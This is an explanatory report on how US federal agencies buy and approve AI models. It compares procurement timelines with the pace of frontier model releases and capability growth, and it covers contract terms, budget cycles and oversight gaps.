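# Government AI Procurement and the Pace of New Models

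## How governments buy and approve AI models

Government AI procurement is the process by which public bodies choose, pay for, approve and supervise AI systems, most of which are built by private companies. Officials designed its steps long before AI existed, for goods that change little between order and delivery, whereas language models usually change in that time. On 23 May 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) that the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received the approvals that let civilian agencies and the military use it with sensitive but unclassified data. Its developer, Anthropic, includes a date in each model's full name. Anthropic's list of withdrawn models, *Model deprecations*, gives this model's date as 20 June 2024, eleven months before the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4, a later generation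 of the same line, is dated 14 May 2025, nine days before the announcement. Anthropic shut down the older model on its own platforms on 28 October 2025, five months after the announcement.

Amazon sets its own retirement dates for the models it hosts, so agencies did not necessarily lose access that day. The example also does not measure today's delay, since by June 2026 AWS (2026) was offering Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model, in the same government cloud. But every check in a public purchase is a person's judgement about a particular product on a particular day, and faster approval alone will not settle what happens to oversight when the product changes faster than officials can finish buying it.

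The question matters especially in the United States because the government now exercises so much of its control over AI through purchasing. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, argues that the country has moved towards regulating AI by contract, an approach she calls "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". If she is right, weaknesses in how the government buys AI also weaken how it regulates AI.

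### From a need to a system in use

A US federal purchase starts with a need, then moves through a budget, a written requirement, a solicitation, an award, security authorization, testing, use and monitoring. In practice the steps overlap, and testing happens at several points. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal contracts. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added instructions specific to AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). These instructions do not bind the intelligence agencies or cover AI that is part of a national security system, so much military buying follows its own procedures.

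The office that will use an AI system identifies the need for it. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, the digital health office wanted an "ambient scribe", software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. OMB expects such an office to involve colleagues from security, privacy, law, budgeting and other fields from the start. Together they must make an initial judgement about whether the system is likely to host high-impact AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. High-impact AI requires safeguards, including a written impact assessment, to protect the people affected by those decisions.

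Some purchases never pass through this stage. When the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor included a chatbot that no requirement called for. The case comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. In GAO's assessment, vendor-led buying can bring upgrades quickly, but a contract without AI terms leaves the agency more exposed to unexpected costs and to a model that becomes less reliable over time.

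Congress grants funds to agencies, whose budget officials then assign a share to the project. This step protects public money by separating the people who want a system from the people who pay for it. The project's share is hard to estimate for AI. Officials at Project Linchpin, an Army AI programme, told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to support it afterwards.

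Programme staff then write the requirement, a statement of what the supplier must deliver, which gives the agency grounds to complain if the supplier falls short. Maven, a programme that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, received its first money without well-defined requirements because the Department of Defense (called the Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" for short) wanted the capability as fast as possible. Officials at the agency that now runs Maven told GAO that without clear requirements in the contracts they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. OMB encourages agencies to specify the result they want and leave the method open, which also leaves room for a better model that appears before the award. Staff research the market at this stage too, but Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, says in GovCIO Media & Research's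 *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement* that such research has lost its relevance by the time anyone writes a contract.

A contracting officer, the official with legal power to commit the government, issues the solicitation, or invitation to bid. The laws that apply at this stage mostly aim to ensure fair competition and honest pricing. Statutes govern the factors on which an agency judges bids, require truthful cost information in negotiations, and forbid people to disclose or obtain protected information about a procurement. The overhaul of the FAR that began in 2025 left these statutes in place, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *FAR Class Deviation 26-08*. For AI, OMB also requires agencies, when practicable, to tell bidders whether the planned use is high-impact or may become so, since that determines how much documentation the winner must produce.

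VA instead ran a contest to choose its ambient scribes, and announced in a notice titled *Ambient Scribe Sole Sources* that it intended to sign contracts with the winners.

At the award, the contracting officer signs a contract with the chosen supplier. Before that, officials compare offers, and OMB requires them to test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". An agency may never get what it fails to secure at this point. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they could not share the output of a damage-assessment model with state and federal partners because they had not obtained the necessary data rights at the award. VA's award to Abridge, one of its contest winners, appears in SAM Daily's *Ambient Scribe Sole Source* (2025). According to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*, VA had meant to choose Nuance,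 a Microsoft company, for the other contract, but late in the process it ended up with a smaller contestant called Knowtex.

To save time, an agency can order from GSA's catalogues of approved vendors with settled prices, or use a contract that another agency has already signed. The Pentagon and certain other agencies can also use other transaction agreements, which cover research, prototypes and follow-on production and fall largely outside the FAR. GAO says the flexibility of these agreements may attract companies that don't usually work with the government, but warns that they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency.

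Even after signing a contract, an agency cannot use an AI system until a senior official grants an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the system's security risk and let it run. For cloud services, the official can draw on FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses a service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed this kind of check in May 2025. Private assessors do some of the checking, and *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the companies under assessment pay them, which creates a conflict of interest.

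Agencies use test and evaluation, before and after fielding a system, to find out whether it does what it should and how it fails, because an ATO does not establish that a model gives good answers. This testing protects users and the public from unsafe or useless systems. Programme managers judge the results with whatever technical specialists they can find. OMB requires agencies that run independent evaluations to use their own test data, as close as possible to the data of real use, and advises them to keep it from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the model to it.

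All five agencies in GAO's study reported trouble choosing methods for this step, and staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, told the auditors that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors struggle to determine when in a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments.

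Once a system is in use, the programme's managers and the officials who administer the contract monitor its performance, look for new risks to privacy and civil rights, and eventually decide whether to renew. OMB requires agencies to write contracts that let them test the system regularly, but its guidance on updates is much weaker. It encourages agencies to make vendors prove that a new version works before deploying it, or return to the previous version if the new one falls short. It asks agencies only to consider requiring notice of new features. An agency can therefore follow the guidance fully and still have no contractual say over which model its staff use.

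### What the government gets for its money

Chaudhry calls AI acquisition "completely different than buying a tank or a truck". The difference is largely in who holds the product. Once the Army accepts a truck, the manufacturer cannot alter it overnight. An agency that buys a chatbot usually buys a licence or pays for usage, and the model stays in a cloud data centre, where staff send it text and receive replies over a network.

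Most of the contracts and agreements GAO examined in depth were for services of this kind. Agencies had reason to prefer them because AI needs continuing assessment. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample also thought the quality of the vendor's service affected outcomes more than the quality of the algorithm.

One company trains the model, another may host it, and a third may hold the contract with the agency. GSA's agreement with OpenAI lets agencies order ChatGPT models from the company directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces, and pay for what they use. VA's notice about the scribes named Carahsoft, a reseller, as an intended contractor, while Fierce Healthcare names Nuance, apparently because Carahsoft was to sell Nuance's product. A reseller can promise a price and a delivery date but has no control over what the developer does to the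 model.

According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*, the government has traditionally bought commercial software under the vendor's standard licence, so far as federal law permits.

A model generation is a developer's new main model, as distinct from small fixes to an existing one. A version is a particular release of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two versions under the same name, dated June and October 2024, so AWS specified "v1" in its announcement. Retirement is the end of service. Anthropic warns customers in advance, and any request to the model fails after the retirement date. Amazon and Anthropic keep separate retirement schedules, so an agency that uses a model through Amazon can lose it on a different day from one that uses it directly through Anthropic.

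A supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or having the agency sign anything. This often appeals to users because the service improves without another purchase, but it is a problem for the officials who approved the service, because the model they tested may no longer be in use.

Rules for buying ordinary software only partly address how AI models change after delivery, although ordinary software changes too. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's software-buying procedure to two scenarios, one with AI and one with conventional software. The guidance was uneven where success depended on controls that matter more for AI and must last for the system's whole life, such as data governance and continued monitoring. Because the paper used scenarios, its finding is about the written guidance,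 not the performance of real programmes.

### Old models, changed models and skipped reviews

People who complain that government buying is too slow for AI may mean any of three problems, and fixing one can make another worse.

A common complaint is that agencies get outdated models. Even when every official does the job properly, the developer may have replaced a model by the time the agency gets it. VA leaders told GAO that at the pace of ordinary contracting, agencies are no longer purchasing innovation. Staff then work with a weaker tool, and the public may face mistakes that a better model would have avoided. For some jobs, though, the older model may be adequate.

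An AI model may change after it is approved, so an agency can have the newest version and know little about it. Reviewing every update from scratch would bring the delay back. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) addresses the legal question of when a change to an AI system used in agency decisions should count as an official act that needs public notice or some other procedure. The paper argues that full process for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment, while no process at all would let agencies avoid the procedures that make their actions legitimate. It proposes requiring procedures for *material* changes, meaning those that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. For example, a benefits model that relied heavily on applicants' work history might rely on medical evidence instead after retraining. That change would be material even if the product's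 name and screen stayed the same.

GSA has since written a version of this idea into its contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes a clause, effective from 19 October 2026, that gives contractors seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. The government may suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors can report a change only if they notice it and recognise it as harmful, which is a lot to expect of a reseller.

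Agencies also skip review to catch up, sometimes as a matter of policy. According to Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy identified governance processes as blockers to be eliminated. Other times, agencies skip review unintentionally. FEMA wanted generative AI to help local communities write their disaster plans, but it could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one. Officials told GAO that the existing contract limited the AI terms they could include, so they could not require the vendor to carry out testing after the award.

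## How many model generations pass during a purchase

Whether FEMA was right to avoid a new contract depends on how long one would have taken and how much models would have advanced by then. Agencies keep good records of only one part of the buying process, and information about the rest comes mostly from officials' estimates. The pace of model progress is better documented, though researchers disagree about what the measurements mean.

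### How long agencies take to buy

The main official evidence on timing is GAO's April 2026 review, which began in October 2024. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four at the Pentagon, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at VA and two at GSA. It also analysed 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies signed for these systems between September 2018 and February 2025. It chose the civilian cases from public inventories and news reports, and the military ones from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It sought a varied sample, which includes airport face matching, seizure detection and Maven. GAO warns that the findings cannot be generalised to all federal AI purchases.

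The timing findings come from GAO's interviews with officials. Senior VA leaders said a contract under the FAR can take two years to award. They blamed the required market research and an approval process that can last up to a year. Staff at the Army's Project Linchpin said the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by operations and maintenance does not reflect the realities of AI. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Commerce Department, thought traditional time frames were a poor fit for the speed of AI development.

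The phrase "can take two years" describes a slow case, and people with a grievance tend to remember slow cases. GAO published no start-to-finish times for the 13 acquisitions it reviewed, which might have shown how common such cases are. When the review came out, the newest contract in the sample was 14 months old, and the agencies had already retired three of the 13 systems, including one that never entered production.

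Procurement administrative lead time is the number of days between a solicitation and the award. In a March 2024 study of Pentagon contracts and orders worth more than $250,000, GAO found that the median lead time for those of $50 million or more rose from 185 days in fiscal year 2019 to 255 days, a little over eight months, in 2022. For those under $50 million, it fell from 36 days to 29. These medians cover everything the Pentagon buys, and AI is a small part of that.

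A median of 29 days and a VA estimate of two years can both be right. The official measure starts when the agency invites bids, so it leaves out the months staff spend finding the money, researching the market and writing the requirement. It stops at the award, before security authorization and most of the testing. It also includes orders on existing contracts, which can skip much of the work a new contract requires.

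Weapons take far longer. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon's major programmes now expect to take just over 12 years on average from programme start to a first usable capability. The 43 programmes that have reached that point took 132 months on average, and another 17 still working towards it expect to take 149. Six more have yet to set a new date after delays, so GAO expects the average to rise.

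Most of these programmes are for ships, aircraft and missiles, but they can include AI components. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle appears in both of GAO's 2026 reports. The April review covered Cyclops, the computer-vision system meant to improve the vehicle's targeting. The July assessment covered the vehicle itself, whose managers did not identify its critical technologies until this year, seven years into the programme.

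### How often developers replace their models

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, logs its results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The log gives the date METR added each result, normally some days or weeks after the model's release, so the gaps between entries are a rough guide to the gaps between releases.

| Developer | Models, with the date METR added them | Average gap |
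|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (6 August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November), GPT-5.2 (4 February 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex (20 February), GPT-5.4 (10 April) | 62 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (6 August 2025), Sonnet 4.5 (30 September), Opus 4.5 (19 December), Opus 4.6 (20 February 2026), Mythos Preview (8 May) | 69 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (3 February 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro (15 April) | 71 days |

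In METR's log, Opus 4.6 follows Opus 4.5 by 63 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the actual gap between the releases as two and a half months, so the log is not far off. The log is incomplete, though, because METR does not measure every model. In the same period, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 without results. Amazon's government cloud had Claude Opus 4.8 by June 2026, which makes three new Opus models in roughly half a year.

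Two and a half months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between numbered releases, but not every numbered release is a new generation. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 belong to the same family, and the Codex models are versions for programming. During the eleven months it took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reach Amazon's government customers, Anthropic released two new main models in the Sonnet line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, or one every five or six months. The gap between generations is therefore roughly two and a half to five months. The lower figure applies if you count every model an agency might have preferred to the one it got.

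### How fast the models improve

A count of generations doesn't show how much each one improved on the last. METR tries to measure this with its time horizon. It collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark, and estimates how long each would take a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

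GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long an expert needs to do it, and an agent usually finishes several times faster.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has shortened. ryan_greenblatt's LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days (seven months) historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026 the usual figure was four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had just added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and it found that some capabilities were still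 growing exponentially.

The pace may have quickened again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in task length sped up in proportion, the doubling time would now be three months or less. But METR's estimate does not measure task length, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so four months is the better-supported doubling time.

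### Two formulas

Two short formulas put the buying speed and the model speed together:

Generations passed = L/G

Growth in task length during the lag = 2^(L/d)

Suppose a purchase takes 24 months, measured from a model's release to its availability to government users. If the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles six times in that period, so the best models at the end can complete tasks about 64 times as long as the best models could at the start. With the older doubling time of seven months, the length doubles about 3.4 times and grows about 11-fold.

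| Lag | Comparable to | Generations passed (G = 2.5 months) | Growth, d = 7 months | Growth, d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Median smaller Pentagon award | 0.4 | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 8 months | Median Pentagon award of $50 million or more | 3.2 | 2.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 12 months | VA's longest contract approval | 4.8 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | VA's longest FAR award | 9.6 | 11-fold | 64-fold |

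If the time between model generations (G) is five months, half as many generations pass during a purchase. If the doubling time (d) is three months, growth is 256-fold over 24 months and about sixfold over 8 months.

In the earlier case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amazon's customers waited eleven months. At the doubling times of 2024 and early 2025, the length of tasks the best public models could handle doubled about twice during that wait, growing roughly fourfold. At today's pace of one doubling every four months, it would grow nearly sevenfold over a wait of the same length.

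The table treats the length of the purchase as the lag, which is right only if the agency chooses a model at the start and receives the same one at the end. This is often not the case, because an agency that buys access to whatever its supplier currently offers can spend two years on the contract and still get a recent model. Its lag is then the time it takes to approve that model. The lag can also be longer than the table shows, because the model the agency chose may already have been several months old.

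The formulas also stop making sense over long periods. The five-year development phase that Project Linchpin's staff complained about contains 15 doublings at four months each, or more than 32,000-fold growth. For a twelve-year weapon programme, the result is meaningless. These figures are unreliable as forecasts, but they do show that a model locked in at the start of a weapon programme will be many generations old at delivery, on any plausible assumption about the pace of progress.

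### How far to trust the numbers

The growth formula depends on the doubling time but not on the horizons themselves, which are less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowance for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

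Even a 10% error in the doubling time matters over a long purchase, because the doubling time is in the exponent. At 4.4 months, the 64-fold growth over two years falls to about 44-fold, and at 3.6 months it rises to about 100-fold. Over eight months, the same errors only change the growth to between about 3.5-fold and 4.7-fold. The formula gives a fair estimate of the effect of a delay of months, but little more than an order of magnitude for a delay of years.

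The newest models are also the hardest to measure. Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which at the current pace is over a year of progress. METR had too few very long tasks to narrow the interval, and it warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are long enough to test a model. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) responded to this problem in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, though according to the second half of its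 title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Part of the fast early growth may have come from how easy that range was to cross.

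METR's tasks may not resemble an agency's work. They are self-contained, and the people METR times on them start with no background, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. In the November update, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful.

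Companies' own records of AI at work show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two- to four-hour research jobs without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures with an extrapolation of METR's chart for the best models of 1 September 2026. The extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate. That puts the horizon on OpenAI's real work at about 12 minutes.

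Naam also argues that horizons on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. If he is right, the second formula greatly overstates what an agency loses by waiting. His comparison relies on an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability and on records from two companies, and Anthropic, which METR found to be speeding up, has published much less. The chart measures progress on tasks that a computer can grade. A buyer with other kinds of work can expect to lose less by waiting, but nobody has yet measured how much less.

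Progress on long programming tasks is weak evidence of progress in many government uses of AI. Of the 13 systems in GAO's sample, for example, one compares faces at airports, one looks for seizures in medical recordings and one answers questions about building maintenance. VA dropped its software for spotting signs of suicidal thinking in survey answers because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost, and a newer model would have had to meet the same standard. GSA, which runs a shared chatbot platform called USAi, tests whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

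The growth figures apply best to work that resembles METR's tasks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses machine learning to detect unusual activity on networks, and attackers can start using a new model the day it comes out. That agency has reason to worry about a fourfold change in eight months.

Some purchases are also quicker than average. GSA launched its OneGov programme of government-wide deals in April 2025 and reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that August. Maven's managers deliver new capabilities in 90-day sprints, about the time between two numbered model releases. An agency that orders from an existing contract may wait only weeks for the award. But if the award takes 29 days and security approval then takes eight months, staff still get a model more than eight months old.

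## How requirements, budgets and contracts fix the choice early

A 29-day award looks quick partly because officials made most of the decisions behind it earlier. By the time an agency invites bids, it has requested funding, described what it wants and formed a view of the market, all with the models then available in mind. Correcting any of this later takes time, so agencies often leave it unchanged.

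### How a choice gets locked

The Pentagon starts planning each year's budget about two years before the US government's fiscal year begins on 1 October. For fiscal year 2028, the armed services draw up their plans during 2026, the President sends a budget to Congress early in 2027, and nobody can spend the money before October 2027. If Congress has not approved funding by then, as is usually the case, agencies operate on temporary funding at roughly the previous year's level and generally cannot start new programmes.

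The Pentagon also uses separate accounts to pay for research, for buying equipment and for running it, and it needs approval from Congress to move large sums between them. Language models fit this division badly because suppliers keep developing them while staff use them.

Funding for rapid upgrades also has to follow the budget calendar. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon ordered the executives who run its buying portfolios to set aside money for these upgrades, such as swapping one software component for a newer one. The requirement begins with the fiscal 2028 budget, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The funds will therefore arrive almost 21 months after the order. At the recent pace, developers would release about eight numbered models in that time.

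Officials also have to guess the price, and all five agencies in GAO's study had trouble understanding AI costs. Suppliers of targeting software for the Army's XM30 vehicle proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for cheaper licences.

Officials then write the requirement, and they can only describe technology they know. Suppose an office wrote in early 2024 that it needed a chatbot to answer questions about uploaded documents. By 2026, an AI agent could also fill in the forms that follow from those documents. But bidders win by meeting the written requirement, so a supplier would have little reason to offer more. OMB therefore recommends a statement of objectives, which sets out the result an agency wants, over a statement of work, which sets out the tasks and may add needless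 limits.

Leaving the requirement open, however, makes it harder to judge what the supplier delivers. Maven's managers began without defined requirements and have since added performance measures to follow-on contracts. They told GAO that they also gave several vendors small contracts to test their systems before committing to larger ones. GSA similarly had no agreed standard for judging the maintenance chatbot that its supplier added unasked, because it had no requirement for a chatbot.

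Officials write the bidding criteria with the suppliers and products from their market research in mind. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, two services that Google displaced. Repeating the research just before the award would catch some changes in the market, but it would also make the purchase take longer.

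Competition law then makes the criteria hard to change. If an agency wants something materially different partway through, it has to amend the solicitation and let bidders revise their offers. A company that thinks the agency broke the rules can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to rule. If the protest arrives promptly, the agency must normally hold back the award or stop work in the meantime, though it can override the pause for urgent reasons. A contracting officer who lets one bidder swap in a model released last week gives the losing bidders an argument for a protest, so it is safer to keep to the published criteria, even if they are outdated.

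A contract often has one base year followed by four option years, in which the agency can extend it at an agreed price without a new competition. Officials must check that an extension is still the best choice, but extending is far less work than buying again. If a new numbered model came out every two and a half months, there would be 24 releases over five years.

An agency can extend a contract despite staff doubts about the product, as FEMA did with its damage-assessment system. Staff found that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor about these concerns but, according to GAO, did not document them, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. The Department of Homeland Security had retired the system by February 2026.

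Agencies can also update old contracts when they extend them. The buying rules OMB issued on 3 April 2025 apply to any option exercised more than 180 days after that date, even if the contract was signed before the rules existed. The supplier has to agree to the new terms, because an option by itself only extends the old ones.

The effect of choosing early depends on what the contract buys. A contract that names a particular model commits the agency to that model, while one that buys access to a supplier's service commits it only to the supplier, and the model can improve during the contract. A service contract keeps staff up to date, but it gives the agency less reason to notice when the model changes.

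### Faster routes and what they give up

The simplest shortcut is to order from one of GSA's catalogues, known as schedules. The Department of Homeland Security did this for FEMA's disaster-plan tool. That contract, whose terms someone else had written before FEMA needed the tool, did not let FEMA require testing after the award. By February 2026 the department had retired this tool too.

Schedules matter more now because the government is steering agencies towards them. In March and April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to consolidate their buying in GSA and to choose commercial products wherever possible. The terms that GSA negotiates will therefore govern more purchases that GSA does not manage. GSA's new AI clause adds some protections to those terms, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA planned to add it to the schedules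 on 6 November. The clause overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's own agreements and requires contractors to report any material violation within 72 hours. The technology blogger Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) reports that it also provides for tests run by the buyer, which FEMA could not get.

However, the clause covers only language models and products in which a language model is a material feature, so it would not apply to systems such as seizure detection or airport face matching. It would apply to a chatbot bundled into maintenance software only if the chatbot counted as a material feature.

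GSA's OneGov deals save agencies from negotiating prices one by one. In the first agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic each charged a nominal $1 for the first year. Prices like these win users quickly, and an agency whose staff have built their work around one product can't easily refuse the next price. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026, when Anthropic's introductory deal was about to end after one extension, GSA replaced it with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase. The lack of a minimum makes it easier to leave. OMB lists minimum spending and exclusive discounts among the practices that concentrate an agency's money with one supplier, and suggests favouring bidders who avoid them.

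GSA's chat platform, USAi, deals with this dependence more directly by offering models from several companies. GSA told GAO that it pays by usage, limits suppliers' access to the chat data and runs reliability tests before signing multi-year contracts. An agency that joins gives up some control over which models it can use and how GSA tests them. GSA's tests may suit general office work, but its officials say high-impact uses need additional testing.

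Other transaction agreements drop most of the FAR's procedures. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. The ceilings limit what the Pentagon may spend and do not commit it to spending the full $800 million. CDAO said the awards showed that military buying could "move at the speed of emerging technology". Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet* reports that each agreement runs for two years.

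Choosing four suppliers at once and asking for their best models avoids committing to a single product, but the arrangement is less transparent. The public learned most of the terms from *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which The Intercept published after suing to obtain more than 400 pages of contract documents. The government had heavily redacted many of them. Later versions added deliverables, but the government removed their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Secrecy is normal for some military work under any type of contract, so the type of agreement explains only part of the secrecy here.

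The documents also show suppliers helping to shape later demand. The four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies, and the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and adoption plans. They also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models, including their own. The reason given in the contracts is that developers know best what is coming. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

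A prototype can also lead to a long commitment without a second competition. The law allows the Pentagon to award the production work directly to the prototype's supplier if it chose that supplier competitively and the prototype succeeded. GAO hears few protests about these agreements, so a rival has little chance to object. The tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks grew out of the July 2025 prototypes, according to The Intercept. The fast first choice has already led to more purchases from the same companies.

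The software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon set up in 2020, lets programme staff write a short statement of needs and refine it with users, without going through the long approval process for weapons requirements. They must deliver a usable first version within a year of first committing funds, and new versions at least annually after that. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software.

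Annual delivery is fast for the military, but nearly five numbered models appear in a year. Programmes on this pathway also normally avoid the reporting to Congress that the law requires for major weapons, so outsiders have fewer chances to catch problems. Catching them would depend more on data governance and continued monitoring, areas where the scenario study of Pentagon software buying found the guidance uneven.

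### What the reforms changed

In April 2025 President Trump also ordered an overhaul of the FAR that would keep only what statutes require or what serves a few stated aims, such as simplicity and national security. New text has come out part by part, and agencies apply it through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the published regulation. *DoD RFO Deviation Part 39* is the Department of Defense's deviation for information technology purchases. It also cites a separate April 2025 order directing the Pentagon to remove or revise its own unnecessary rules.

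Class deviations take effect before the formal rulemaking that normally lets the public comment on a regulation. That speed suits a fast-moving market, but a supplier may sign a contract under one version of the rules and renew it under another. Agencies can still consult the public first, as GSA did before issuing its AI clause as a deviation. Will reports that GSA adopted some of the comments.

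Congress wrote parts of the reform into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. The President signed it on 18 December 2025, 78 days into the fiscal year it covered, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1802 replaces the officials who oversaw separate programmes with portfolio acquisition executives, who oversee groups of them. These executives should find it easier to replace a failing product with a better one, although Congress still controls large transfers of money.

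LexBlog reports that section 824 calls for guidance on judging bidders by their commercial record, or by something other than past performance when a requirement has little precedent. Both provisions help newcomers compete, since few companies have a long record of supplying AI agents to an army.

Section 1826 exempts companies that do little traditional defence work from several duties, including handing over certified cost data. This removes paperwork that keeps such companies away, but also information that a contracting officer could use to challenge a price. The effect is probably small for ordinary chatbots, since sellers of commercial products already had an exemption, and larger for AI built specially for the military.

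These reforms mostly shorten the time between writing a requirement and signing a contract. They barely change the two-year budget calendar. Protests can also still halt work, largely as before, except where agencies move to contracting routes that rivals cannot easily challenge.

### The safety terms that contracts now carry

Civilian agencies get their AI contract terms mainly from OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22). Its firmest rules concern data. A contract must permanently bar the supplier from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public inputs, or on the outputs, without the agency's explicit consent.

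The memorandum also requires contracts to include protections against lock-in, such as portable data and models, transparent prices, and rights to code and models that the supplier produces under the contract. Agencies should decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system. Once they decide not to extend a contract, they should work with the supplier on continued access to data and anything derived from it. For an agency with a model several generations old, these terms may matter more than any rule on model quality, because they make it cheaper to switch.

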